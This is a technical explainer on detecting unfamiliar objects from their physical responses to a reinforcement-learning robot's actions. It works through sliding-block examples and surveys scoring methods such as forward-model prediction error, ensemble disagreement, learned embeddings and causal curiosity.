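# Detecting unfamiliar objects from how they respond to a reinforcement-learning agent's actions

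## What counts as an unfamiliar object for a trained robot?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A robot arm, for example, might earn reward each time it moves a block to a target on a table. Training produces a policy, a rule that turns what the agent observes (camera images, joint angles, forces at the wrist) into its next action. Policies tend to work well in conditions like those they were trained in and behave unpredictably in others. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of noticing when conditions no longer match those in training. An object can look ordinary and still be unfamiliar because it is heavier or slipperier than anything the robot has handled before. The robot can detect this by acting on the object and comparing how it responds with how known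 objects respond.

That comparison uses the trajectory, a record of one episode, which is one attempt at the task from start to finish. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) writes it as a list with one entry per time step, containing the observed state, the action, the reward, the next state and a flag for the end of the episode. The transition function gives the probability of every possible next state, given the current state and action. Mass and friction affect these probabilities, though the agent neither observes them directly nor controls them. Such fixed features are hidden properties. *GalilAI* (Sontakke, Iota and colleagues, 2021), the work most directly on this problem, calls them causal factors.

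Researchers have not settled what "out of distribution" should mean for an agent that acts. In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) sort the possible definitions into two groups, those based on states the agent rarely or never visited in training and those based on changed transitions between familiar states and actions. A heavier block on the same table fits the second group, because the scene and the push are the same and only the outcome differs. Under that second kind of definition, an object is unfamiliar when its response to the agent's actions falls outside what the training objects produced.

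### Two blocks that look alike

Two blocks have the same size and colour, but one has a mass of 0.5 kg and the other has a metal core and a mass of 0.707 kg. The robot gives each the same short push along the table.

The push delivers an impulse J (the force multiplied by the time it lasts, in newton-seconds), and a block of mass m sets off at speed J/m. Friction then slows it at the rate μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction between block and table and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². Anything that starts at speed v and slows at that rate stops after a distance v²/(2μg). Putting J/m in place of v gives the length of the slide:

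d = J²/(2μgm²)

With an impulse of J = 0.5 N·s and a friction coefficient of μ = 0.4, the 0.5 kg block starts at 1 m/s and slides 12.7 cm. The 0.707 kg block starts at 0.707 m/s and slides 6.4 cm. The sliding distance is inversely proportional to the square of the mass, so 41% more mass halves the distance.

In *Let's Push Things Forward*, a survey of robot pushing, Stüber, Zito and Stolkin (2019) point out that friction is usually unknown and that the outcome of a push is sensitive to small differences in how it begins. Repeated real pushes on the same 0.5 kg block would therefore scatter around 12.7 cm. Much of the early work they review also assumes motion so slow that inertia hardly matters. The object then stops when the pusher stops, so there is no free slide to measure, and extra mass instead increases the force the robot needs to keep the block moving.

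### What a camera leaves open

The camera records the same picture of both blocks. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that objects that look similar may differ substantially in mass because of their contents or internal structure. According to the survey, a robot can get evidence about an object's mass from the forces during a lift, narrow down its friction from how it moves under controlled contact, and learn how soft it is from how it deforms under load.

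Vision does allow a first guess at mass. *PhysQuantAgent* (Yokomizo, Miyanishi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well vision-language models, which process images and text together, estimate the mass of small everyday objects. The dataset has about 300 videos of objects from roughly a gram to 5 kg. Each score is the smaller of the true and estimated masses divided by the larger, so a perfect estimate scores 1. Two models averaged between 0.72 and 0.81, depending on the model and on visual aids such as a scale drawn over the image. A guess of that quality can help a robot set its first grip force, but it doesn't help distinguish the two blocks. A model that estimated 0.595 kg for both would score 0.84 on each, above every average in that range, without being able to tell them apart. One of the aids was a picture of the object's interior, which an image generator drew from the outside view.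 Yokomizo and colleagues report that these pictures sometimes contained things that did not exist.

Researchers have built versions of the two-block situation. *D-REX* (2026) describes three 3D-printed replicas with the same shape but different amounts of plastic inside. The researchers identified each replica's mass by applying identical pushes to it and to a simulated object. *IMBench* (Maurya, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a simulated test of robot manipulation, includes a task in which the robot must sort three identical-looking cubes of 50, 100 and 200 g by mass. The robot can distinguish them only by the force and torque at its wrist during a trial lift.

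That sorting task is one of two in which vision alone does not reveal the deciding fact. On these two tasks, OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 scored 94% both for identifying the constraints and for planning. When it had to carry out its plans, with force readings available, it completed none of the hidden-state tasks that Maurya and colleagues ran. Recognizing that a cube needs lifting is evidently easier than lifting it and using the reading.

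Touch helps people identify objects too. *Interactive Perception* (Bohg, Hausman and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment by the psychologist James Gibson in which people had to find a reference object among a set of irregular shapes. They were right 49% of the time from a single image, 72% when they watched the objects rotate, and 99% when they could hold and turn them. Gibson's task concerned shape, which a picture can partly show. Bohg and colleagues also cite earlier work claiming that a robot cannot determine an object's weight at all without physical interaction.

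### Three sources of a changed response

An object can look unfamiliar without behaving unfamiliarly, and vice versa. A mug in a colour the robot has never seen behaves familiarly if it has the weight and grip of the mugs the robot trained on. The block with the metal core may look familiar but behave unfamiliarly, depending on the robot's training.

**A new value of a property that varied.** Suppose the training blocks ranged from 0.4 to 0.8 kg, and the standard push slid the lightest 19.9 cm and the heaviest 5.0 cm. A block of 0.707 kg may not have been among them, but it slides 6.4 cm, well inside that range, and a policy that copes with the training blocks has a fair chance of coping with this one. Sontakke and colleagues count such a case as in-task. Their definition does not limit how far the value may move, so a 2 kg block would also be in-task. But that block would slide only 0.8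 cm, far less than any training block, so its response makes it unfamiliar. The designers may still have meant the robot to handle it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes the conditions that designers intend a system for from the conditions that its training data adequately cover.

An object can be unfamiliar because it differs in a property that was constant during training. If every training block had a friction coefficient of 0.4, the policy never had to adjust for friction. A 0.5 kg block with a rubber underside and a coefficient of 0.8 would then be unfamiliar, and it slides 6.4 cm. Sontakke and colleagues call this kind of change out-of-task. Which properties count depends on the training. In some of their experiments mass varied during training, and in others it stayed constant until the test.

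**A change in the robot or its sensors** can also produce a recorded slide of 6.4 cm, even with an ordinary block on an ordinary table. The block slides that far if a worn motor delivers 0.354 N·s when the policy commands 0.5 N·s. A camera fault that halves every distance gives the same reading when the block travels 12.7 cm. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021) lists mechanical wear among the reasons conditions drift after a robot goes into service.

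| What differs | Mass (kg) | Friction | Impulse (N·s) | True slide (cm) | Recorded slide (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Heavier block | 0.707 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Rubber underside | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Worn motor | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.354 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Camera fault | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 12.7 | 6.4 |

These calculated slides show how little a robot can learn from one measurement. A robot trained only on 0.5 kg blocks would have reason to raise an alarm in each of the last four rows, but it could not tell those cases apart. A robot trained on blocks of 0.4 to 0.8 kg would have no reason to raise an alarm in any row, because some of its training blocks also slid 6.4 cm. It would miss the rubber underside until another action, such as a lift, showed that the block was too light to slide such a short distance.

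The usual categories do not separate the object from the robot either. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes sensory anomalies, which change the agent's observations but not the physics, from semantic anomalies, which change the transition function. By these definitions, the camera fault is sensory, while the worn motor, the heavy block and the rubber underside are all semantic. Sontakke and colleagues likewise put a broken actuator (a motor that moves a joint) in the same out-of-task class as a block of a new size. Someone deciding whether to repair the arm or handle the block more carefully needs to know whether the change is in the robot or the object.

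### The agent's actions produce the evidence

An agent in a control loop largely makes its own data, since every action changes the state in which it must act next. An image classifier's labels, by contrast, have no effect on which image comes next. Hodge and colleagues therefore define "out of distribution" in reinforcement learning in terms of the agent's interactions with its environment, whereas other kinds of machine learning define it in terms of data. They add that the agent also lacks labels marking cases as normal or abnormal.

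Sontakke and colleagues observe that an agent can miss a change altogether if its policy never leads it to the part of the environment that changed. For example, a robot trained to press a button beside a block may never touch the block, in which case its trajectories are the same whether the block has a mass of 0.5 kg or 5 kg. Any score that a detector computes from those trajectories will have the same distribution for both masses, so a better detector would not help.

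A robot needs contact with an object to get evidence about its weight, but contact is sometimes not enough. A strong arm that corrects its own position errors may carry both blocks along nearly the same path. The difference then appears in the force at the wrist, and a robot that does not record this force learns almost nothing about a block's weight by lifting it.

Sontakke and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent that has learned to land an aircraft in all sorts of crosswinds. If an engine fails and the agent attributes the odd motion to strong wind, it may send more fuel to the engines, which could be disastrous. An experienced pilot might instead yaw the aircraft from side to side and conclude from the sluggish response that an engine had failed. This yawing is a probe, an action taken to learn something rather than to complete the task.

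The record must also include the action. Bohg and colleagues argue that the same action in the same environment yields repeatable signals, and that this regularity weakens if the analyst ignores which action preceded the signals. For a 0.5 kg block, a slide of 6.4 cm is surprising after a push of 0.5 N·s but matches the formula's prediction after a deliberately weaker push of 0.354 N·s.

Testing a detector is harder for the same reason. A researcher can fairly test a classifier by blurring a stored photograph, but cannot tell from a stored trajectory what the policy would have done next if the block had stopped short. Mittag and colleagues therefore edit recordings only for faults such as corrupted observations. For faults in the actions or the physics, they run the policy again with the fault present.

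### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector turns each comparison into a number called the behavioural discrepancy, which is larger the more an object's response differs from that of known objects to the same actions. For a robot trained only on 0.5 kg blocks, the simplest version is the difference in centimetres between the observed slide and the 12.7 cm that those blocks slide. The heavier block scores a little over 6.

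The system raises an alarm when an object's score exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 3 cm, it would flag the heavier block and still allow a fair amount of variation among ordinary ones.

The false-alarm rate is the share of familiar cases that raise an alarm. If a push raises an alarm when the block's slide differs from the expected distance by more than 3 cm, and this happens on 5 of 100 pushes of familiar blocks, the rate is 5% per push. A reported rate has to include its unit, such as per push or per block, because a robot that pushes each block ten times has ten chances to raise a false alarm on every familiar block.

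The detection rate is the share of unfamiliar cases that raise an alarm. Lowering the threshold can raise this rate, but it usually causes more false alarms too, so neither rate is very informative without the other. Hodge and colleagues recommend that engineers specify a maximum false-alarm rate at a stated detection rate.

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar case scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. A value of 0.5 means chance performance, and 1 means perfect separation. For the robot that presses the button and never touches the block, a detector would have an AUROC of 0.5 on changes in the block's mass. A detector with an AUROC near 1 can still fail in use if someone sets its threshold badly, because AUROC measures only how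 well the scores rank the cases.

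## How is the difference between two objects' responses measured?

If each push yields a single number, such as the distance an object slides, a detector can simply subtract one distance from the other. But a robot usually records many quantities at every time step, so the detector needs a rule for reducing two recordings, or a recording and a prediction, to one score. Researchers use six main kinds of signal, each of which needs different data and fails in different circumstances.

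### Distance between trajectories

The most direct method is to carry out the same sequence of actions on two objects and measure how far apart the trajectories lie. If o_t is the observation of the known object at time step t and o′_t is the observation of the new one, the distance over T steps is

D = ‖o_1 − o′_1‖ + ‖o_2 − o′_2‖ + … + ‖o_T − o′_T‖

where the bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance. Sontakke and colleagues build their definition of a causal factor on such a distance, though they leave the exact choice open. A property counts as a causal factor if some action sequence makes the trajectories fall into groups more than a minimum distance ε apart. Their example is a lift with a fixed force, which divides objects by mass into those that rise and those that stay put.

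Suppose a camera records the position of each sliding block every 0.1 seconds, starting at the push. The 0.5 kg block is at 0, 8.0, 12.2, 12.7 and 12.7 cm. The 0.707 kg block is at 0, 5.1, 6.4, 6.4 and 6.4 cm. The gaps between the two blocks' positions at these five times add up to about 21 cm.

Point-by-point comparison is sensitive to timing. If the robot pushes an ordinary 0.5 kg block 0.1 seconds late, the camera records 0, 0, 8.0, 12.2 and 12.7 cm, and the gaps add up to about 13 cm although nothing about the block has changed. Dynamic time warping corrects for this by letting one time step in a recording match several in the other, as long as the order stays the same. It finds the matching with the smallest total distance by filling in a table, one pair of time steps at a time:

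C(i, j) = ‖o_i − o′_j‖ + the smallest of C(i−1, j), C(i, j−1) and C(i−1, j−1)

The last entry of the table is the distance between the recordings. It is zero for the late push but still about 21 cm for the heavier block, because no shift in time turns a 6.4 cm slide into a 12.7 cm one. However, time warping can also remove a real difference. A heavy drawer that opens as far as a light one, only more slowly, passes through the same positions in the same order, so the distance between their recordings is nearly zero.

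Both versions need recordings of known objects under exactly the same actions and from the same starting position, with enough repeats to show how much the responses usually vary. They also need a common scale for the measured quantities. If a recording contains positions in metres and forces in newtons, the forces will usually dominate the sum because their values are larger.

### Prediction error of a forward model

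Few robots can store a reference recording for every action sequence they might carry out. A forward model takes the place of those recordings. It is a learned function f that predicts the next state from the current state s_t and action a_t, and engineers train it on data from familiar objects. The score is the squared distance between what happened and what the model predicted:

e_t = ‖s_(t+1) − f(s_t, a_t)‖²

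An error of 6 cm means little without knowing how much familiar blocks vary. Dividing the error by the standard deviation σ, a measure of that usual scatter, gives a number that is comparable across quantities. Take a model trained only on 0.5 kg blocks that predicts a slide of 12.7 cm with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The 0.707 kg block slides 6.4 cm, so its score is

z = |6.4 − 12.7| / 1 = 6.3 standard deviations

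If the slides of ordinary blocks followed a bell curve (normal distribution), a deviation this large in either direction would occur about once in three billion pushes. Real pushes produce extreme slides more often than that distribution predicts, so the odds should not be taken literally, but the score is clearly high.

A model trained on blocks of 0.4 to 0.8 kg would give the same 6.4 cm slide a very different score. If training covered that range evenly and the model cannot observe mass, its best prediction for the standard push is 10.0 cm, with a standard deviation of about 4.2 cm. The slide is then only 0.9 standard deviations from the prediction.

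Learned models also typically make larger errors late in an episode and near contacts, as Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) point out in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*. One of their detectors therefore computes how improbable each transition is under the forward model and compares that value with the mean and standard deviation for the same time step in normal episodes.

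**The smallest sampled error.** A widely used version of prediction error comes from Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. Their detector, PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model), contains five neural networks trained on different random resamplings of the same data. Each network outputs a mean and a variance for every quantity in the next state. The detector draws 200 possible next states from each network, 1,000 in all, and measures the error of each. The final score is the smallest:

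score = min over m and k of (1/n) ‖s_(t+1) − ŝ^(m,k)‖²

Here ŝ^(m,k) is the k-th sample from network m, and n is the number of quantities in the state. Haider and colleagues also tried the mean, median and maximum, but the minimum worked best in all their test scenarios. They say this is because one correct prediction is enough to call a transition familiar.

Suppose all five networks predict that the sliding block will travel 12.7 cm, with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The lowest of 1,000 samples will typically be around 9.5 cm, so the heavier block, which slides 6.4 cm, has an error of about 3.1 cm. For an ordinary block, at least one sample will nearly always be very close to the observed slide. With enough samples the score would approach zero for any object, but here it would take several billion to get one near 6.4 cm.

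A faulty reading of the current state also spoils the prediction, so sensor noise can look like changed physics. *TRIAGE* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by training five forward models on clean observations and on copies with two levels of added noise. The correct answer is always the clean change of state, so the models learn to discount the noise and their error rises mainly when something physical changes, such as mass or friction. *TRIAGE* checks the sensors with a separate score, the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an observation lies from the average of normal observations, allowing for how widely each quantity varies and how the quantities vary together.

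Even with good sensors, a large error is ambiguous. Mittag and colleagues note that it may mean the transition is abnormal or only that it is hard to predict. They tried to separate the two cases by training a second model to predict backwards, from the next state to the current one, and subtracting its log-probability from the forward model's. They reasoned that a transition that was merely hard to predict would have a low probability under both models. In their tests, the subtraction gave no measurable benefit over a forward model of the same size.

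Any method that judges one step at a time is weak at detecting small, persistent changes. Nasvytis and colleagues argue that forward models are unlikely to detect anomalies that are correlated over time but hardly affect single transitions, and that most decision rules ignore past scores. For example, a 0.52 kg block slides about 1 cm less than a 0.5 kg block, which is only one standard deviation for a single push. If the errors of separate pushes are independent, the average of 16 pushes has a standard deviation of 0.25 cm, so the same 1 cm difference is four standard deviations. Another approach is to predict further ahead. The detector in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* feeds its predictions back in as inputs to forecast several future states, then monitors the errors.

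**Comparing two models.** Sontakke and colleagues used a related score as a baseline for their method. They trained one set of networks on a known environment and another on the test environment, then computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions, which measures how far one probability distribution differs from another. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means μ₁ and μ₂, it equals (μ₁ − μ₂)²/(2σ²). For example, if the two models predict 12.7 and 6.4 cm with σ = 1 cm, the divergence is 19.8. This score requires the robot to handle the new object long enough to train a second model, whereas an ordinary prediction error is available after one push.

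### Disagreement among forward models

An ensemble also provides a score that does not involve the outcome at all. If M models predict next states ŝ^(1) to ŝ^(M), and s̄ is their average, the disagreement is the variance of the predictions:

u_t = (1/M) × the sum of ‖ŝ^(m) − s̄‖² over all M models

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, used the disagreement between several models' predictions as a reward to make agents explore, including a physical robot arm that learned to interact with objects. The models start from different random parameters and train on different samples of the data. Their predictions converge where the agent has plenty of experience and scatter where it has little. Computing the disagreement requires no labelled anomalies and no observation of the next state, so a robot can do it before it acts.

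Pathak and colleagues chose disagreement between models over prediction error because some actions have random outcomes. With enough data, the models all learn to predict the average outcome of such an action, so their disagreement falls while their prediction error stays high. An agent rewarded for prediction error would therefore keep repeating the action.

Disagreement is weak at detecting a hidden property for the same reason that it is useful for exploration. Suppose five models trained on 0.5 kg blocks predict slides of 12.5, 12.6, 12.7, 12.8 and 12.9 cm. The variance of these predictions is only 0.02 cm². It is the same whether the block in front of the robot has a mass of 0.5 or 0.707 kg, because the models' only inputs are the state and the action, which are the same in both cases. When the heavier block stops after 6.4 cm, all five predictions are wrong by about 6 cm.

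Prediction error measures whether the outcome matched the prediction, while disagreement between models measures whether they had enough training data to settle on a prediction for this state and action. A block with an unfamiliar mass can be in a familiar state and receive a familiar action, so the models can agree closely and still be wrong. Disagreement may rise later if the short slide leaves the block somewhere training blocks rarely stopped, but that rise would reflect the block's unusual position.

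*Biased Dreams* (2026) notes that researchers typically interpret agreement among models as evidence that the models match the true dynamics. Haider and colleagues found agreement unreliable for detecting changed physics. They computed the variance of the predictions and the smallest sampled error from the same ensemble, and the variance did worse in all four of their simulated tasks. On cart-pole, where a cart must balance a pole, the variance had an AUROC of 0.49, compared with 0.96 for the smallest sampled error. They conjecture that the models often make similar, overconfident mistakes in anomalous states.

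In other experiments, disagreement correlated with error under some conditions. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), which tested a learned model of a robot's dynamics, reports a correlation of 0.995 after allowing for the commanded speed and the difficulty of each episode. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), the correlation was 0.678 in situations like those the task policy produces, but only 0.027 in randomly generated ones. Disagreement also tracked error less well as the starting situation and the later actions moved away from the training data. Even a near-perfect correlation across states would not help tell the two blocks apart, since their disagreement scores before the push are equal by construction.

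Conversely, prediction error can be low in a situation the policy has never experienced. For example, an ordinary block may slide exactly as predicted in a corner of the table that the robot never visited. Prashant and colleagues criticise detectors of changed transitions, including that of Haider and colleagues, for being unable to identify an unfamiliar state as the cause of a problem. Someone who wants to detect both unfamiliar objects and unfamiliar situations therefore has reason to compute both scores and keep them separate.

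### Distance between learned embeddings

Some agents learn to summarise the hidden properties of their surroundings as a short list of numbers called an embedding. An encoder, usually a neural network, reads part of a trajectory and produces the embedding z. Objects that respond alike should receive similar embeddings, so a natural score is the distance from the new object to the nearest training object:

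score = min over i of ‖z_new − z_i‖

The encoder needs training data from varied objects. If the robot has handled only 0.5 kg blocks, the encoder can fit the data without representing mass, so it may give the heavier block the same embedding as all the others.

An embedding can also attribute a change to the wrong cause. Sontakke and colleagues describe an agent trained on cubes of various masses that fails to lift a new one. The embedding of the new case lies close to those of heavy cubes, even if the cube is light and the actuator is broken. The rubber-bottomed block from the earlier example would cause the same confusion. An encoder trained on blocks that differed only in mass can represent a short slide only as a high mass, so it may place the 0.5 kg rubber block next to an ordinary 0.7 kg block. The distance is then close to zero, although the rubber block differs in a way the robot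 has never encountered. GalilAI therefore uses the nearest training cases only as a starting point and carries out further experiments to check the match.

### Estimates of mass and friction

A robot can also estimate the physical property itself and check whether the value lies within the training range. If the training values of a property ran from h_min to h_max and the new estimate is ĥ, the score is how far ĥ lies outside:

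score = the largest of 0, h_min − ĥ and ĥ − h_max

Rearranging the sliding formula gives an estimate of mass, m̂ = J/√(2μgd). For a push of 0.5 N·s, a friction coefficient of 0.4 and a slide of 6.4 cm, the estimate is about 0.71 kg. That is 0.21 kg above the training mass for a robot trained only on 0.5 kg blocks, but well inside the training range for one trained on blocks of 0.4 to 0.8 kg. A 1 cm uncertainty in the slide distance makes the estimate uncertain by roughly 0.06 kg, so the first robot could classify the block as unfamiliar with fair confidence.

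This method produces a score that people can interpret. "This block is 0.21 kg heavier than any in training" is more useful to an operator than a distance between two embeddings. The method needs a physical formula, a simulator that engineers can fit to the observed motion, or training objects with known properties.

Its main weakness is that one action may not determine the property. For a push of fixed strength, the length of the slide depends only on the product μm². This is 0.2 kg² for both the heavier block and the rubber-bottomed one, so they slide equally far. The estimate of 0.71 kg is correct only if the friction coefficient is still 0.4, and the robot needs a second action, such as a lift, to check. An estimate within the training range also doesn't guarantee that the object is familiar, since it may differ in something the formula leaves out, such as liquid that moves around inside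 it.

### Signs in the policy

The remaining signals come from the agent's own policy and rewards, so they need no separate model of the physics. One is entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its choice over the available actions:

H = −(the sum of π(a|s) ln π(a|s) over all actions a)

π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s. With two actions, entropy is 0.69 when each has a probability of 50% and 0.06 when one has a probability of 99%. Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, used high entropy as a sign that the agent had reached a state it did not encounter in training. They reported that it was competitive with established methods in the environments they tested.

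Value estimates offer another sign. Many agents learn a Q-value for each action, which is the total future reward they expect after taking it. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much Q-values varied, either across separately trained networks or across repeated runs of one network with random parts switched off. They changed physical properties in simulated tasks, for instance setting the pole in cart-pole to between a tenth and ten times its normal length. With a pole four times the normal length, the spread across networks exceeded the alarm threshold almost from the first step. In a pendulum-swinging task, the spread across repeated runs exceeded the threshold even under normal conditions, especially mid-episode.

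Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro tested the detectors on changes they had already found to make the trained policy fail, so the results do not cover an unfamiliar object that the policy handles successfully. Entropy and Q-values also depend on what the agent observes, so they are the same for the two identical-looking blocks before the first push.

Falling reward is the simplest sign to monitor, and it requires only a record of rewards under normal conditions. However, it often appears late, because the task must already be going worse, and it may never appear at all. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that an environment can in theory change drastically without affecting the reward, and they exclude such cases from their study.

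### When the policy corrects itself

A capable policy can make an unfamiliar object look familiar. Suppose the task is to slide a block 12.7 cm, and the policy learns from a first contact that the 0.707 kg block resists more than usual, so it increases the push from 0.5 to 0.707 N·s. The heavier block then sets off at 1 m/s, as an ordinary block does after the usual push, slows at the same rate and stops at the same place. A detector that compares only the paths of the blocks gives a score of zero, and the reward is also normal.

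The evidence is now in the actions. An ordinary 0.5 kg block would slide 25.5 cm after a push of 0.707 N·s, so the observed slide of 12.7 cm is 12.8 cm shorter than a correct forward model of that block would predict. This discrepancy is twice the one produced by the standard push.

| Block (kg) | Push (N·s) | Slide (cm) | Difference from the usual 12.7 cm | Difference from the prediction for that push |
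|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 12.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.354 | 6.4 | 6.3 | 0 |
| 0.707 | 0.5 | 6.4 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 0.707 | 0.707 | 12.7 | 0 | 12.8 |

Ignoring the action causes both kinds of mistake in this table. An ordinary block triggers a false alarm when the robot pushes it gently, and the heavier block goes undetected when the robot pushes it harder.

Haider and colleagues observed this kind of masking in simulation. Their cart-pole policy coped so well with strong disturbances that its reward fell by only 2% on average. None of the six detectors that used states without actions had an AUROC above 0.55. Adding actions to two of them raised their scores to about 0.65. PEDM, which predicts the result of each action, reached 0.96.

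The benefit is sometimes smaller. Across six simulated environments, Mittag and colleagues found that including the action raised AUROC by only 0.010, possibly because a fixed policy tends to choose the same action in the same state, so the state already carries most of the information about the action. The gain should be greatest when the policy reacts to something missing from the detector's state, such as the force on the wrist.

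A robot can account for its actions in two ways. It can replay a stored sequence of actions without letting the policy correct them, and compare the result with recordings of known objects under the same sequence. Any difference beyond the usual variation must then come from the object, the robot or the surroundings. But without corrections, the robot may drop or topple something, and the replay has to start from nearly the same position as the recordings. The robot can instead let the policy act freely and use a forward model to predict how a known object would have responded to each action.

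The score also depends on whether the detector receives the commanded action or the delivered one. Mittag and colleagues use the action that the policy commanded, which can differ from what a faulty motor delivers. With the worn motor from the earlier example, a model given the command predicts that an ordinary block will slide 12.7 cm, so the actual slide of 6.4 cm looks abnormal. A model given a force sensor's measurement of the actual push predicts 6.4 cm, which matches the slide. Comparing the two predictions can therefore help distinguish a motor fault from a heavy object.

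A forward model is only useful here if its training included similar actions. If the robot never pushed harder than 0.6 N·s in training, the prediction of 25.5 cm for a push of 0.707 N·s is an extrapolation, and a large error may come from the model instead of the block. High disagreement among the models would be a sign of extrapolation. The robot could then repeat the test with a push of 0.5 N·s, where its predictions are reliable.

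## Which actions make a hidden difference show?

A robot cannot tell the rubber-bottomed block from the heavier one with the standard push, because both slide 6.4 cm. Statisticians call this confounding, because two causes affect the same outcome and the robot cannot tell from the data how much each contributed. Repeating the push does not help, and neither does pushing harder, since doubling the impulse sends both blocks 25.5 cm.

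Lifting distinguishes the rubber-bottomed block from the heavier one. An upward force of 6 N raises the rubber-bottomed block, which weighs 4.9 N, but not the heavier block, which weighs 6.9 N. The table's friction makes no difference because neither block slides. The robot needs a firm grip, though, because if its fingers slipped, the result would also depend on the friction between the fingers and the block.

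Tipping a block over one edge also works against its weight, if there is enough friction to keep it from sliding. *Multi-Modal Non-Prehensile Estimation of Physical Parameters via Press-and-Pull Tipping* (2026) uses this action to estimate physical properties. *Nudge Before You Push* (2026) uses probing by touch for robot navigation.

### What a push can still reveal

The two blocks slide the same distance but at different speeds. The rubber-bottomed block sets off at 1 m/s and stops after 0.13 seconds, while the heavier one sets off at 0.707 m/s and stops after 0.18 seconds. A robot could work out the mass from the starting speed and the friction from the rate of slowing, but it would need a fast sensor to measure the speed throughout the slide. A camera that takes a picture every 0.1 seconds would show a difference only in the first picture after the push, with the rubber-bottomed block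 at 6.1 cm and the heavier one at 5.1 cm. Both would be at 6.4 cm in every later picture.

*PhyPush* (2026) estimates an object's mass and friction from the velocity of the robot's hand during one push, without cameras or other external sensors. The method assumes that the object's mass is evenly distributed.

Slow pushes also confound mass with friction. When inertia hardly matters, the force needed to keep a block moving is μmg, which depends only on the product of mass and friction. That force is 3.9 N for the rubber-bottomed block and 2.8 N for the heavier one, so a force sensor can tell these two apart. But a 1 kg block with a friction coefficient of 0.4 would also need 3.9 N. Combining a slow push with a quick one separates the two properties. The slow push gives μm, the sliding distance after the quick push gives μm², and dividing the second by the first gives the mass.

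Song and Boularias (2020) ran into this problem in *A Probabilistic Model for Planar Sliding of Objects with Unknown Material Properties*, where a real robot pushed six objects, including a book and a hammer, five times each. They modelled each object as a grid of 28 to 88 cells, each with its own mass and friction, and searched for values that reproduced the observed motion. Different searches produced quite different masses and frictions, but the products of the two were similar, and all the resulting models predicted sliding well.

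The ambiguity became a problem at the edge of the table, where the distribution of mass determines whether an object falls. Song and Boularias's earlier method, from *Learning to Slide Unknown Objects with Differentiable Physics Simulations* (2020), produced a single solution that could get the masses badly wrong. Their later method keeps many candidate models and chooses a resting place only if the object would stay balanced there with a probability above 90%.

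### The causal selector function

Sontakke, Mehrjou and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Curiosity*, the work on which GalilAI builds, define a function that expresses which hidden properties matter at a given moment. They call it the causal selector function:

f_sel(H, s_t, a_t)

H is the set of all hidden properties, s_t is the current state and a_t is the action. The function returns the subset of H that affects the next state. A property h belongs to that subset if changing its value, with the state and action held the same, changes the probabilities of what happens next:

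p(s_(t+1) | do(h = v), s_t, a_t) ≠ p(s_(t+1) | do(h = v′), s_t, a_t)

The notation do(h = v) means that someone sets the property to v, as opposed to merely finding it at that value.

If the robot moves its hand without touching the block, none of the block's hidden properties affects the outcome. During a steady push along the table, mass and friction both matter. If the block is already sliding freely, only friction matters, because the block slows at the rate μg whatever its mass. When the robot pulls upward on a firmly held block, only mass matters, though gravity would too if it varied.

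Sontakke and colleagues define a good experiment as a sequence of actions for which this function returns the same single property at every time step, though no one computes the function.

A lift with a fixed force meets that description only roughly. The definition requires any two different values to produce different outcomes, but a 6 N lift shows only whether a block is lighter than about 0.61 kg. Blocks of 0.7 and 0.9 kg, for example, both stay on the table. A robot could come closer to meeting the definition by raising the force gradually and noting the force at which the block leaves the table.

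### Causal curiosity

An agent does not know in advance that lifting isolates mass. Causal curiosity is a reward that lets it find such actions by trial and error, without labels for mass or friction. The agent has a set of training environments, each containing one object. It carries out the same sequence of actions in all of them, records the trajectories and divides them into two clusters, C₁ and C₂. The reward is

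R = (smallest distance between a trajectory in C₁ and one in C₂) − (largest distance within C₁) − (largest distance within C₂)

R is high when the clusters are far apart and each cluster is tight. The distance measure is soft dynamic time warping, a smoothed version of the time warping described earlier. Sontakke and colleagues call R a modified silhouette score, after a standard measure of how well data fall into clusters.

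This example of how the score works uses four blocks, one for each combination of two masses and two friction coefficients. For simplicity, the distance between two trajectories is the difference in the blocks' final positions.

| Block | Slide after the standard push (cm) | Rise after 0.3 s of a 6 N lift (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 kg, friction 0.4 | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 kg, friction 0.8 | 6.4 | 9.9 |
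| 0.707 kg, friction 0.4 | 6.4 | 0 |
| 0.707 kg, friction 0.8 | 3.2 | 0 |

The best division of the pushed blocks puts the block that slid 12.7 cm in one cluster and the remaining three in another. The gap between clusters is 6.4 cm and the spread within the larger one is 3.2 cm, so R = 3.2. This grouping matches neither mass nor friction. Lifting the blocks separates them exactly by mass, with R = 9.9.

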